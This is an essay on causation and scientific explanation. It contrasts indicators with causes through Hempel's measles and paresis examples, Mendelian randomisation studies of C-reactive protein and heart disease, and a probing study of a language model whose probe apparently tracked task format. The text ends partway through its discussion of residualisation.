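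Hitchcock, like the philosopher James Woodward, held that an explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different. Salmon largely accepted this. In 1997 he wrote that neither statistical relevance nor a connecting process explains anything without the other. He compared a map of causal processes to a map of a telephone network, which shows who can talk to whom but not what they say. He also accepted that causal claims involve claims about what would otherwise have happened. When people say that a baseball broke a window, they mean in part that the window would have survived if the ball had missed it. The falling barometer did not cause the storm in this sense, because the storm would have come even if the needle had stuck.

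## Measles spots and paresis: the dispute over Hempel's symmetry thesis

Hempel discussed a medical example with the same structure as the barometer. Early in a case of measles, small whitish marks, or Koplik spots, appear on the lining of the cheeks. The rash comes later. A doctor who sees the spots can confidently predict the rash, but the spots do not cause it, because the measles virus produces both. The doctor's reasoning fits the deductive-nomological model:

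- The later signs of measles always follow Koplik spots.
- This patient has Koplik spots.
- Therefore this patient will develop the later signs of measles.

If the generalisation at the top is a law, this is an adequate prediction in Hempel's sense. If every adequate prediction is also potentially an explanation, then the spots explain the rash once it has appeared.

### Hempel's reply about laws

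Hempel conceded that it sounds wrong to say a patient developed the later symptoms of measles because of the spots, but he denied that the case was a decisive objection. He suggested that we may be reluctant to say this because we doubt that the generalisation, that the later symptoms always follow the spots, is a law. Perhaps a doctor could produce the spots without a full case of measles by injecting a little of the virus into one place. The spots would still be a reliable sign, since such injections would be extremely rare, but the later symptoms would not always follow the spots. The generalisation would then not be a law, so an argument that relied on it would not be a deductive-nomological explanation.

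This reply fits Hempel's view that a law, unlike the generalisation about the bald school board, also supports claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. If an injection could produce the spots alone, the generalisation about measles fails the same test, which does not refer to causes.

Yet no one would think of the injection from the records of ordinary patients alone. One thinks of it by knowing that the virus produces the spots locally and the rash by spreading through the body, and then imagining an intervention that causes one without the other. This is like pushing down a barometer's needle by hand. Hempel's criterion for a law may be free of causal notions, but he used causal knowledge to find the exception. A defender of Hempel could accept this, since a definition of a law need not include a method for finding counterexamples.

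A worse problem is that the reply depends on a contingent fact about measles, that something could produce the spots without the rash. If nothing could, the generalisation would pass as a law, and Hempel would have to say that the spots explain the rash, even though they would still be a symptom. Compton scattering is a real case of this kind. For a collision of known energy, one can use a conservation law to deduce the electron's energy from the outgoing photon's. No intervention will produce an exception, but the photon's energy still does not explain the electron's.

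The reply also covers only deductive arguments. Suppose that 99% of people with Koplik spots later develop the rash. The spots then make the rash very probable, as Hempel's inductive-statistical model requires. But Hempel also required a statistical explanation to take account of any known information that would change the probability. This requirement might exclude the spots once doctors know about the virus, though it would not have excluded them earlier.

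Hempel gave a different reason for leaving the question open. The philosopher Israel Scheffler had pointed out that people can predict from past cases without stating any law. A long record of coin tosses supports a prediction about the next series but does not explain its outcome. On Rudolf Carnap's theory of probability, such a prediction needs no law, because the evidence supports it directly. On some other theories, the prediction depends on an unstated assumption that the tosses come from a random process. That assumption is a statistical law, so the prediction is a potential explanation after all. Neither view solves the problem of symptoms, because someone could know the exact statistical law connecting the spots with the rash and still not know why the rash appeared.

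### Scriven's argument from paresis

Koplik spots challenge the claim that whatever predicts an event can also explain it. Scriven challenged the converse, that whatever explains an event could also have predicted it, which Hempel thought was secure. His example was paresis, a brain disease that can develop years after a syphilis infection. Only people with untreated latent syphilis get paresis, but most of them never do. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2018), in *Inference, Explanation, and Asymmetry*, put the proportion who get it at 25%.

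Scriven argued that we can explain a patient's paresis by pointing to the earlier syphilis, because nothing else causes paresis. But if we had known beforehand only that the patient had syphilis, we should have predicted that paresis would not follow. If Scriven was right, a good explanation of an event can be useless for predicting it.

Hempel answered that syphilis cannot explain paresis by itself, because paresis follows it so rarely. Syphilis is a necessary condition for paresis, but necessary conditions do not generally explain outcomes. A man must buy a ticket to win first prize in the Irish sweepstakes, for example, but having bought one does not explain why he won.

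He also suggested why the explanation seems adequate. Strong ultraviolet radiation causes skin cancer in some people but not in most. Suppose that some people are so sensitive to radiation that they always develop cancer after strong exposure. If we know only that a man was exposed, we have no reason to think he is sensitive until he develops cancer where the radiation struck. His exposure and sensitivity together explain the cancer, and anyone who had known of both beforehand could have predicted it. Similarly, a person who explains paresis by citing syphilis may be tacitly assuming some further susceptibility, for which the paresis itself is the evidence.

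Hempel called such explanations "self-evidencing". He argued that they need not be circular, because the outcome is evidence for one of the premises without being a premise itself. Dark lines in a star's spectrum may be the only evidence that its atmosphere contains helium, but the helium still explains the lines. An engineer may learn that metal fatigue was severe enough to bring down a bridge only because the bridge fell. On Hempel's view, these cases are consistent with the symmetry thesis, which is only that people *could* have used the explanation to predict the event if they had known all the facts it cites.

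Helium is a better example than susceptibility to paresis. Chemists can study helium in a laboratory, and optical theory connects it with lines at particular wavelengths. If all anyone can say about a patient's susceptibility is that it leads from syphilis to paresis, citing it adds very little. Hempel thought researchers might one day find an independent test for such dispositions. That is reasonable in medicine, but it assumes there is a further factor to find.

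### Salmon's uranium atom

Salmon chose an example in which physicists have good reason to think that there is no further factor. In an alloy of uranium-238, which is radioactive, and lead-206, which is stable, a single atom decays during one minute. Salmon explained why that atom decayed by saying that it was a uranium atom. The half-life of uranium-238 is 4.5 billion years, so the chance that a given uranium atom decays in a given minute is about 3 in 10 million billion, while the chance for a lead atom is zero. According to the best physical theory, nothing else about a uranium atom makes it more or less likely to decay in that minute.

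One can try to restore high probability by considering more atoms. In a little over a millionth of a gram of uranium-238, an average of one atom decays each minute, so the chance of at least one decay in a given minute is about 63%. Salmon accepted that such reasoning explains why improbable events occasionally happen, but it does not explain why this particular atom decayed in that minute. If an explanation must show that the event was to be expected, this atom's decay has no explanation.

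Salmon treated paresis the same way. People with untreated latent syphilis have a much higher chance of paresis than people in general, and on his statistical-relevance model that is enough for syphilis to explain it. Doctors may later find what distinguishes the patients who will develop paresis, which would improve the explanation, but the present explanation's value does not depend on such a discovery. Looking back on the debate, Salmon wrote that "high probability per se has no particular virtue", and that what matters is getting the objective probabilities right.

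He also had an answer to the worry about necessary conditions. A boy has to be born before he can become a delinquent, but his birth does not help explain his delinquency, because all boys were born and the fact does not divide them into groups with different chances of delinquency. Having a sweepstakes ticket helps explain why this man won when most people in Ireland did not, but not why he won when other ticket-holders lost. Likewise, syphilis helps explain why this patient has paresis when a healthy neighbour does not, but not why he has it when another patient with untreated syphilis does not. Scriven and Hempel therefore seem to have been answering different questions.

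Koplik spots predict the measles rash almost perfectly without explaining it, whereas syphilis, on Salmon's view, explains paresis even though it is a poor predictor of it. Lowering the probability required of an explanation would allow syphilis to count, but it would also allow symptoms to count. Suppose that 1% of a population has untreated latent syphilis, that 25% of these people develop paresis, and that a blood test detects 95% of the infections and gives a false positive for 1% of everyone else. If the test's errors are unrelated to paresis, a person who tests positive has about a 12% chance of developing it, nearly fifty times the chance in the whole population. The test result is a strong indicator of paresis but does not explain it. Salmon could exclude the result because the infection screens it off, but that rule has the difficulties with remote causes that the valve and the tank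 illustrated.

### Mellor's defence of high probability

The philosopher D. H. Mellor thought that Salmon had conceded too much. On Salmon's account, if untreated syphilis explains why one patient developed paresis, it equally explains why another untreated patient did not. In *Probable Explanation*, Mellor (1976) called this view of explanation "rather startling" and proposed a test to exclude it, under which nothing explains an event if it would explain just as well why the event did not happen.

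He illustrated the point with an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. A weedkiller makes 80% of the poison oak plants sprayed with it lose their leaves. The spraying explains why a plant lost its leaves, but it surely does not explain why another plant kept them. Mellor added that this would still be true if the weedkiller worked on only 40% of plants. Spraying explains the loss of leaves because it makes that loss more likely than it would otherwise be.

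Mellor agreed with Salmon that explanations are not inferences, since we usually know already that the event happened and do not need an argument to convince us. He still wanted explanations to give the event a high probability, because we ask for an explanation when, as far as we know, things might have gone otherwise. The more probable a cause makes the event, the more it reduces that possibility and the better it explains the event. A sufficient cause removes the possibility entirely.

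This gives a different answer to Scriven. Smoking explains a man's lung cancer in the weak sense that it makes the cancer more likely, and in that sense it is also a better basis for predicting the cancer than not smoking would be. In the strong sense, something is a real basis for prediction only if it makes the event more likely than not, and smoking does not really explain the cancer either unless it raises the chance above one half. Mellor concluded that Scriven had used the weak sense of "explain" and the strong sense of "predict". When both words are used in equally strong senses, every good explanation is still a good basis for prediction.

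This answer commits Mellor to saying that nothing explains, in the strict sense, why a fair coin lands tails ten times running, although the coin's fairness explains why it did not land heads ten times. Nor does anything explain, in that sense, why the uranium atom decays. Mellor accepted these consequences. His account has more difficulty with causes that lower the probability of their effects, like the branch that sent the golf ball into the hole.

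Mellor's argument also does not support the idea that indicators explain. Mellor argues that an explanation must raise the probability of the event, or make it high, and Koplik spots do both. Excluding them requires a restriction on which facts may appear in an explanation. Mellor's phrase "prospective causes" does exclude the spots, but only because it assumes the distinction between causes and symptoms.

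### Explanations as sturdy inferences

Khalifa and colleagues tried to recover that distinction from inference alone, keeping Hempel's idea that explanations are inferences while accounting for why a tower's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse. On their account, an inference can explain only if it is "sturdy", meaning that it succeeds where its competitors fail. To test this, one lists the other serious ways of inferring the same conclusion, supposes that their premises are false, and checks whether the original inference still works.

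Their example is the Empire State Building, which is 1,454 feet tall. When the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon, the building casts a shadow of 1,454 / tan 60°, or about 839.5 feet. One can infer the height from either the shadow or the architects' design. If the architects had designed a building of a different height, its shadow would also have been different, so the inference from a shadow of 839.5 feet to a height of 1,454 feet fails under that supposition. Because the inference is not sturdy, it does not explain the height.

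The inference from the building's height to its shadow passes a similar test. A competing inference starts from a reliable measurement of the shadow, but the building would still have cast the shadow if nobody had measured it.

Khalifa and colleagues count it as an advantage of their account that it also covers explanations without causes. For example, at any moment there are two opposite points on the equator with the same temperature. If D(x) is the temperature at a point x minus the temperature at the opposite point x′, then D(x′) = −D(x). Temperature varies continuously, so if D is positive at one of the two points and negative at the other, it must be zero somewhere between them. This explains why there must be such a pair, whereas a description of the weather at two particular places would explain only why those places match. The explanation runs in only one direction, though not because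 of any cause.

Even so, Khalifa and colleagues rely on causation in a harder example. One billiard ball, A, rolls at 1 metre per second into a resting ball of the same mass, B. Afterwards A moves at 0.6 metres per second and B at 0.8. Conservation of energy requires 1² = 0.6² + 0.8², so A's earlier speed can be calculated from the two later speeds as easily as B's later speed can be calculated from A's two speeds. To show that the backward calculation is not an explanation, Khalifa and colleagues add a third ball, C, which had set A moving. But if C had been moving at another speed, some other arrangement might still have given A the same speed, and the backward inference would still hold. If they rule out all other arrangements, both inferences fail. They get the right result only by holding other causes fixed in the way that James Woodward's theory of causation prescribes.

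They argue that inference still comes first, because causes matter in this example by making some inferences sturdy, and other explanations manage without causes. That may be right about explanation in general, but the explanation of symptoms still depends mostly on causation. If a measles patient had no infection, the inference from the spots to the rash would fail, as it should. If the patient had no spots, whether the inference from the infection to the rash survived would depend on how we interpreted their absence. It survives if we imagine an infected patient whose spots failed to appear, but not if we take the missing spots as a sign that there was no infection, in which case neither inference is sturdy. The first reading is the right one for this purpose, but the reason is causal, since removing a symptom leaves its cause in place.

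Khalifa and colleagues' rule for causal cases concerns inferences from later events to earlier ones. Koplik spots come before the rash, so excluding them as an explanation of the rash needs a further argument of the same kind. Khalifa and colleagues leave paresis for future work.

### Explanations that generate new predictions

All these defences concern whether an explanation could have been used to predict the event it explains. Douglas dropped that requirement. She thinks the symmetry thesis failed because it was too strict. She finds a sign of the later neglect of prediction in Hempel's work. His 1948 paper with Oppenheim included a paragraph attributing the importance of explanation to its "potential predictive force", but that paragraph is missing from his 1965 reprint.

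Douglas argues that people, unlike perhaps Laplace's demon, need explanations because they cannot keep track of every fact. Explanations help them organise what they know and work out what to expect in situations they have not yet met. She adds that people cannot rely on the feeling that they understand, citing the philosopher J. D. Trout's argument that this feeling can come from overconfidence and hindsight. New predictions provide a check. A story about how the leopard got its spots may be satisfying and even causal, but she does not count it as a scientific explanation if it leads to no successful predictions. *State of the field* (Magnus and Douglas 2013) later defended successful new predictions as a source of assurance about phenomena and theories that scientists can rarely get in other ways.

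Hempel's example from Galileo fits this view well. Gunners knew from experience that a cannon fires furthest when it points 45 degrees above the horizontal. They could use the rule without knowing why it held. Galileo derived it from his laws of motion, which in modern notation give the range as v² sin(2θ)/g for a shot with speed v and elevation θ. The same derivation showed that shots at equal angles above and below 45 degrees, such as 40 and 50, travel equally far. Galileo thought that perhaps nobody had observed this.

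On Douglas's account, paresis is no longer a problem for the link between explanation and prediction. Syphilis can explain a patient's paresis even if the explanation does not predict that this patient will develop it, because other predictions can support the explanation, such as that treating syphilis early will prevent paresis.

An indicator that shares a cause with what it predicts can produce any number of successful predictions. Every new child with Koplik spots gives a doctor another chance to predict a rash correctly. If explanation required only generating predictions, the spots would explain the rash. Douglas offers predictive success as a mark of *scientific* explanation, but she does not claim that anything that predicts must explain, and she calls the falling barometer "a lousy explanation of the weather".

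An explanation and a mere indicator can lead to different predictions outside the usual conditions. Evangelista Torricelli proposed that the weight of the air holds up the liquid in a barometer. He thought the same weight explained why a pump could raise water only about 34 feet. Since mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, the air should support a column of mercury a little under two and a half feet high. His explanation also implied that the column should be shorter at higher altitudes, where there is less air above. A few years later, Blaise Pascal's brother-in-law carried a barometer up the Puy de Dôme, a mountain in central France, and found that the column did get shorter. Someone who knew only that storms follow a falling barometer would have expected a storm on the way up.

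*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes a related argument about neural networks, that what a network computes is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. An indicator may predict well in new cases like those already seen. A claim that it *explains* the outcome also has consequences for cases in which something changes the indicator in an unusual way, as the climb changed the barometer reading and Hempel's injection would produce the spots.

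## C-reactive protein and heart disease

Hempel imagined an injection that would produce measles spots without measles. For C-reactive protein (CRP), a similar test occurs naturally. The liver releases this protein into the blood during inflammation, and people with more of it are more likely to develop coronary heart disease, in which fatty deposits called plaques narrow the arteries that supply the heart. CRP binds to the particles that carry LDL cholesterol and is present in plaques. CRP could therefore cause the disease, or it could only be a sign of something else that does.

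### How well CRP predicts heart disease

*Targeting Residual Inflammatory Risk* describes an early result from the Physicians' Health Study, an American trial that had stored blood from healthy middle-aged men. The quarter of the men with the most CRP were 2.9 times as likely to have a heart attack as the quarter with the least.

Larger studies found a weaker association. In *C-reactive protein concentration and risk of coronary heart disease, stroke, and mortality* (2010), Fletcher, Kaptoge and colleagues pooled the records of 160,309 people with no history of vascular disease. When they adjusted for age and sex, the risk ratio for coronary disease (the risk in one group divided by the risk in another) was 1.63 for people with three times as much CRP. It fell to 1.37 when they also adjusted for smoking, blood pressure, diabetes, weight, blood fats and alcohol. Among people whose fibrinogen,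 another marker of inflammation, had been measured, adjusting for fibrinogen as well lowered the ratio to 1.23.

A threefold difference in CRP is about one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, so CRP can be compared with other risk factors. With the same adjustments, the risk ratio was 1.35 per standard deviation of systolic blood pressure and 1.28 per standard deviation of non-HDL cholesterol, which is mostly LDL. CRP therefore predicts coronary disease about as well as these two risk factors, which doctors routinely treat.

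The remaining ratio of 1.23 could reflect an effect of CRP itself, or confounders that the studies measured badly or not at all. Fibrinogen had a ratio of 1.21 after adjustment for CRP, so each marker was still predictive after adjustment for the other, as we would expect if both were imperfect indicators of the same thing. Fletcher and colleagues also found that CRP predicted deaths from other causes about as well as deaths from vascular disease. It was associated with several cancers, lung disease and deaths from external causes. These associations are only weak evidence that CRP is a general sign of poor health rather than a specific cause of heart disease, because smoking also predicts many kinds of death and does cause heart disease.

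Another possibility is that heart disease raises CRP before it causes any symptoms, as *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study Data* points out. CRP would then predict a diagnosis because the disease had already begun.

### Mendelian randomisation

The ideal test would raise CRP in randomly chosen people and change nothing else about them. As of 2011, no trial had tested whether a treatment specific to CRP prevented heart disease. Mendelian randomisation uses inherited genetic differences in place of a treatment.

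Everyone has two copies of the CRP gene, one from each parent. Some variants of the gene make the liver produce more CRP without changing the protein itself. Each parent passes on one of their two copies at random, largely independently of the child's other inherited traits. On average, people with a variant that raises CRP should therefore smoke as much, weigh as much and have the same blood pressure as people without it. Heart disease cannot change the genes a person inherited, so early disease cannot explain an association between the variant and later illness. If CRP causes heart disease, the disease should be more common in people with more copies of the variant.

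The method also predicts how much more. The C Reactive Protein Coronary Heart Disease Genetics Collaboration (2011), in *Association between C reactive protein and coronary heart disease*, applied it to 194,418 people from 47 studies, of whom 46,557 had coronary disease. In these data, a threefold higher CRP concentration went with an adjusted risk ratio of 1.33. Suppose that this whole association is causal, and that one copy of a variant raises the natural logarithm of CRP by d. Since the standard deviation of that logarithm is 1.05,

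expected risk ratio per copy = 1.33^(d/1.05)

For the variant rs1205, d is 0.18, which gives an expected ratio of 1.05. The table compares the expected ratio with the one the collaboration found for each of the four variants it studied.

| Variant | Rise in CRP per copy | Expected risk ratio | Observed risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rs3093077 | 23% | 1.06 | 0.93 (0.87–1.00) |
| rs1205 | 19% | 1.05 | 1.00 (0.98–1.02) |
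| rs1130864 | 14% | 1.04 | 0.98 (0.96–1.00) |
| rs1800947 | 30% | 1.07 | 0.99 (0.94–1.03) |

Every expected value lies above the observed interval. Combining the variants, the collaboration estimated that a threefold rise in CRP from genetic causes has a risk ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.13. It concluded that CRP is "unlikely to be even a modest causal factor". The interval is compatible with a small effect, but it excludes a risk ratio of 1.33.

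The argument depends on the assumption that the variants affect heart disease only through CRP, if at all. The collaboration looked for links between the variants and 21 other characteristics, including cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and other markers of inflammation, and found no consistent ones. Biology also supports the assumption, because the variants are in the gene that codes for CRP and there is no obvious way they could affect heart disease other than through CRP.

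A variant elsewhere in the genome may affect heart disease in ways that don't involve CRP. *Incorporating biological and clinical insights into variant choice for Mendelian randomisation* describes an analysis of CRP-predicting variants from across the genome. Some of the variants that raise CRP were associated with more heart disease and others with less. If they all acted only through CRP, the associations should have been in the same direction, so at least some of the variants must affect heart disease in other ways.

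None of this made CRP a worse predictor. *Systemic inflammation and health outcomes in patients receiving treatment for atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease* found that patients with at least 2 milligrams of CRP per litre of blood had a 39% risk of a major cardiovascular event within five years, against 23% for patients with less. After adjustment for other risk factors, the rate of events was still 30% higher in the group with more CRP. A doctor can therefore use CRP to identify patients at higher risk, whether or not CRP itself causes harm.

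### Interleukin-6

If CRP does not cause heart disease, something connected with it probably does. An obvious candidate is interleukin-6, a signalling protein that stimulates the liver to make CRP. If interleukin-6 also damages arteries, it is related to CRP and heart disease much as air pressure is to the barometer and the storm:

CRP ← interleukin-6 → heart disease

Cells respond to interleukin-6 through a receptor, and a common variant of the receptor's gene weakens the response. In 2012 the IL6R Genetics Consortium and the Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration pooled 82 studies of this variant, which included about 51,000 patients with coronary disease. Each copy of the variant lowered CRP by about 7.5% and the risk of coronary disease by about 3.4%.

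People with the receptor variant have less CRP and less heart disease, but this doesn't show that CRP is harmful. The receptor acts upstream of CRP, so the variant also changes everything else that interleukin-6 affects. Variants in the CRP gene, which change only CRP, make no difference to the risk. Together, these results suggest that the receptor and its signals are the cause. Each copy of the receptor variant also *raised* the amount of interleukin-6 in the blood by about 15% while weakening its effect on cells, so the concentration of interleukin-6 can be misleading too.

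CANTOS, a trial published in 2017, tested canakinumab, an antibody that blocks interleukin-1β, which stimulates the production of interleukin-6. The 10,061 patients had all had a heart attack and had CRP levels of at least 2 milligrams per litre. On the middle of three doses, there were 3.86 heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths per 100 patients per year, compared with 4.50 on placebo. Huxiu's *IL-6三连败，被“重创”的心血管炎症假说？* (2026) contrasts this 15% reduction with the failure of methotrexate, a broader anti-inflammatory drug. Canakinumab did not lower LDL cholesterol, so its benefit probably came from reducing inflammation. It also increased fatal infections.

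NephJC's *ZEUS* (2026) reports that, in a later analysis of CANTOS, the benefit of canakinumab was proportional to how strongly interleukin-6 responded to it. This seemed to show more exactly how the drug worked, but CANTOS randomised who received canakinumab, not how far each patient's interleukin-6 fell. Patients with a large fall may have been healthier in other ways, so interleukin-6 was again only an indicator in this analysis.

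A trial called ZEUS then tested interleukin-6 directly, using ziltivekimab, an antibody that binds to it. The patients had diseased arteries, chronic kidney disease and raised CRP. Campbell (2026), in *ZEUS*, gives the results for 6,376 of them, followed for a median of 33 months:

| | Ziltivekimab | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,184 | 3,192 |
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 561 (17.6%) | 565 (17.7%) |
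| Serious infection | 20.4% | 17.9% |

Compared with placebo, the drug lowered free interleukin-6 by 76 percentage points and CRP by 64. The hazard ratio for cardiovascular events, which compares the rates in the two groups, was 0.99 (95% interval 0.88 to 1.11).

If CRP stayed about level on placebo, the drug cut it almost threefold. If CRP had caused the ratio of 1.37 in the cohort studies, a cut that large should have prevented about a quarter of events. The comparison is rough because the cohort studies followed healthier people for longer, but the trial result is far from that prediction. In CANTOS, the middle dose of canakinumab reduced events even though it lowered CRP by only 37 percentage points more than placebo. The amount by which a drug lowers CRP is therefore a poor guide to its benefit.

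The result for interleukin-6 is harder to interpret. Scaling the receptor variant's effect to match the drug's fall in CRP suggests that ziltivekimab should have prevented about a third of events. But the variant acts from birth, while the drug acted for less than three years in patients whose arteries were already diseased. The trial's investigators also noted that the genetic evidence concerns the receptor, which ziltivekimab does not block. Their patients were about ten years older than those in CANTOS and had more kidney disease, diabetes and heart failure. Paul Ridker, who led both trials, suggested that the drug might work in other patients, or that the right target might lie further upstream.

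Any of these could be right, but the investigators proposed them after seeing the result. Kolata (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that experts disagreed about whether inflammation causes the disease or is only a marker of it. In September 2026 Novo Nordisk, which makes the drug, stopped two trials in heart failure. Redacción médica's *Novo Nordisk suspende dos ensayos de su medicamento para enfermedades cardiovasculares* (2026) gives lack of efficacy as the reason. Results from another trial, in acute coronary disease, are not yet available. The case against CRP as a cause is strong, but the role of interleukin-6 is uncertain.

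### Woodward's interventionist account

These studies all ask what happens to heart disease when something changes the indicator or its causes. James Woodward made this question the basis of a theory of causation and explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets it out, X causes Y if and only if there is a possible intervention on X that would change Y or the probability of its values. In Woodward's definition, I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

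- I causes the change in X.
- While I acts, X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- I affects Y, if at all, only through X.
- I is not correlated with other causes of Y that act by routes avoiding X.

The CRP variants approximately meet these conditions. They fail the second because a carrier's CRP still rises with an infection. But people inherit the variants by chance, so the extra CRP the variants produce is independent of whatever else raises it. This is enough to separate CRP's effect from that of a common cause.

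Explaining why Y has the value it has requires a causal generalisation Y = f(X), the actual value of X, and what the generalisation implies about how Y would have differed if an intervention had changed X. Woodward calls this answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". A patient's high CRP does not help explain their heart attack if lowering it would not have changed their risk. LDL cholesterol does help explain heart attacks, since genetic studies confirm that it contributes to coronary disease. But cholesterol was a slightly weaker predictor than CRP in the cohort data, so ranking the two by how well they predict would not have indicated that cholesterol is the one that helps explain the disease.

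As with the sticking valve and the barometer, Woodward's account also distinguishes two cases that screening off cannot. Suppose the state of a patient's arteries screens off CRP from heart attacks. This could be because CRP damages the arteries, or because damaged arteries raise CRP. In the first case, raising CRP from outside would make heart attacks more common, so CRP counts as a cause. In the second, raising it would not have that effect, so CRP does not count as a cause.

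The intervention must be possible at least in principle, and researchers who use a real one must have grounds to think it does not affect the outcome by any other route. An answer also holds only over some range of changes. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, until it breaks. Woodward calls this kind of stability "invariance". The CRP variants produce lifelong differences of 14 to 30% per copy, whereas a serious infection can multiply CRP by up to 10,000. The genetic results therefore provide little evidence about whether such a surge could harm the heart.

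### Is the account circular?

Woodward defines causation by interventions and interventions by causation. Critics object that a definition of this kind cannot tell anyone what causation is.

Woodward replies that his account does not try to reduce causation to something else, and that the circularity is not vicious. We can decide whether I is an intervention on X with respect to Y without already knowing whether X causes Y, which is the question the intervention is meant to answer. We need to know that I changes X, has no route to Y except through X, and is not correlated with other causes of Y.

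The CRP studies support this reply. To choose their variants, the researchers relied on a good deal of causal knowledge, such as which gene codes for CRP and that interleukin-6 acts upstream of it. But they could not tell from this knowledge whether CRP causes heart disease. Many researchers had thought it might, and the studies were needed to find out.

Someone who knew no causes at all could not use Woodward's account to find the first one, because they could not tell an intervention from any other change. This will disappoint anyone who hoped, as Salmon did in 1971, to build explanation from probabilities alone. But the account at least makes clear which causal facts a given test takes for granted, so that others can check them.

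### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

We can change an indicator with a treatment and still learn little about whether the indicator is a cause. After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Doctors in the 1980s knew that these patients were more likely to die suddenly, and many prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. It was reasonable to suspect that the extra beats could set off a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm.

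The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the practice of using drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which were treated as a warning sign. Each patient first took a drug, and the main comparison included only patients whose extra beats it suppressed. The investigators randomly assigned 755 of these patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they had suppressed the extra beats. The investigators reported in 1991 that after an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo. Arrhythmia or cardiac arrest caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

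The trial showed that suppressing extra beats with these drugs does not save lives, and that a reduction in extra beats is not evidence that a treatment works. It did not show that the beats had been a poor predictor, because the original observation concerned untreated patients and could still be entirely correct.

Nor did the trial show that extra beats are harmless. Encainide and flecainide slow the spread of electrical signals through the heart, and in a damaged heart this can itself start a fatal rhythm. The drugs therefore had a route to death that avoided the extra beats, which violates Woodward's third condition:

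extra beats ← drug → death

If the two groups are treated as equal in size, about 26 of the patients on the drugs would have died without them. If the extra beats were harmless, the drugs caused 37 additional deaths. If the beats would have caused 10 of the 26 deaths, suppressing them saved 10 people, and the drugs killed 47 others. Both cases give a total of 63 deaths. Researchers could tell them apart only with a treatment that stopped the beats without the drugs' other, harmful effect, or with separate evidence of how many deaths that effect caused. Interventions on neural networks can raise the same problem when they change several things at once.

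Ziltivekimab also had unwanted effects, including more serious infections. Some harm to the heart or blood vessels could in principle have masked a small benefit from blocking interleukin-6, although nothing in the results suggests a large harm. Such masking is much less likely with the CRP variants, because they alter only the amount of one protein.

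## A reasoning probe that read the format of the question

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe that seemed to detect what kind of reasoning a language model was doing, then argued that it detected the format of the task instead. Unlike the researchers who had to search for whatever links CRP to heart disease, they knew the common cause from the start because they had built it into their data.

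Philosophers traditionally distinguish three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are, induction generalises from observed cases, and abduction looks for the best explanation of the evidence. Sahoo and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, 250 questions for each kind from existing tests.

| Dataset | Label | Task | Options | Model's accuracy |
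|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive | Solve a logic problem about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Inductive | Answer a science question | 4 | 93.6% |
| αNLI | Abductive | Choose the hypothesis that best explains two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the label. In the early layers the probe did little better than guessing, which is unsurprising because every prompt ends in the same words and information about the question takes several layers to reach the last token. At layer 32 the probe labelled every question correctly, including those held out of training. Researchers often take a result like this as evidence that a model represents the kinds of reasoning differently.

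### A common cause in the choice of dataset

Nobody had examined the questions one by one to decide what reasoning each required. Every LogiQA question counted as deductive because it came from LogiQA. A probe trained to name the dataset would therefore have exactly the same labels to learn, and it too scored 100%. The choice of dataset fixed the label, and it also fixed the vocabulary, layout and number of options, all of which leave traces in the activations:

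label ← choice of dataset → wording and format → activations

If the datasets really do call for different kinds of reasoning, and the model responds accordingly, there is also another path:

label ← choice of dataset → reasoning required → activations

The probe would score 100% with either path alone. The number of options alone is enough to get two thirds of the labels right, since every two-option question is abductive and guessing gets half of the others right. (Sahoo and colleagues report only 33.3% for a classifier given only this number, which is no better than guessing and so looks like an error.) When they left out the two-option questions, the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly. The remaining differences include the passage that comes with a LogiQA question and the scientific vocabulary of ARC.

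The best evidence that the probe detected the source of a question is that its predictions matched the labels every time. Sahoo and colleagues admit that the labels are rough and that some ARC questions probably involve a mixture of reasoning. If the probe had detected the reasoning itself, its predictions should sometimes have differed from the labels.

### Residualisation

To test whether anything besides format was present, Sahoo and colleagues used residualisation. This means predicting each activation from the nuisance variables, subtracting the prediction, and training a new probe on what is left, the residuals:

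residual = activation − activation predicted from the nuisance variables

In an imaginary set of 20 questions, half are deductive and half are abductive. Most of the deductive questions have four options, and most of the abductive ones have two. One activation equals twice the number of options, plus 1 if the question is deductive. The best prediction of this activation from the number of options alone is its average across questions with that many options.

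| Type of question | Number | Activation | Prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive, four options | 8 | 9 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| Abductive, four options | 2 | 8 | 8.8 | −0.8 |
| Deductive, two options | 2 | 5 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Abductive, two options | 8 | 4 | 4.2 | −0.2 |

Before the subtraction, the average activation is 8.2 for deductive questions and 4.8 for abductive ones, a difference of 3.4 that comes mostly from the number of options. After the subtraction, the averages are 0.32 and −0.32. The deductive residuals are all positive and the abductive ones all negative, so a probe could still separate the two types. If the activation had depended only on the number of options, every residual would have been zero.

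Residualisation resembles holding the pressure fixed in the storm example, where the barometer made no difference to the chance of a storm once the pressure was known. But the two procedures are not equivalent. If we hold the number of options fixed by comparing only questions with four, the deductive ones are higher by 1, which is the true effect. Residualisation leaves a difference of only 0.64. Deductive questions usually have four options, so the prediction gives the options credit for part of what the reasoning contributed. In general, if r is the correlation between the label and a single nuisance variable,

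difference that remains = true difference × (1 − r²)

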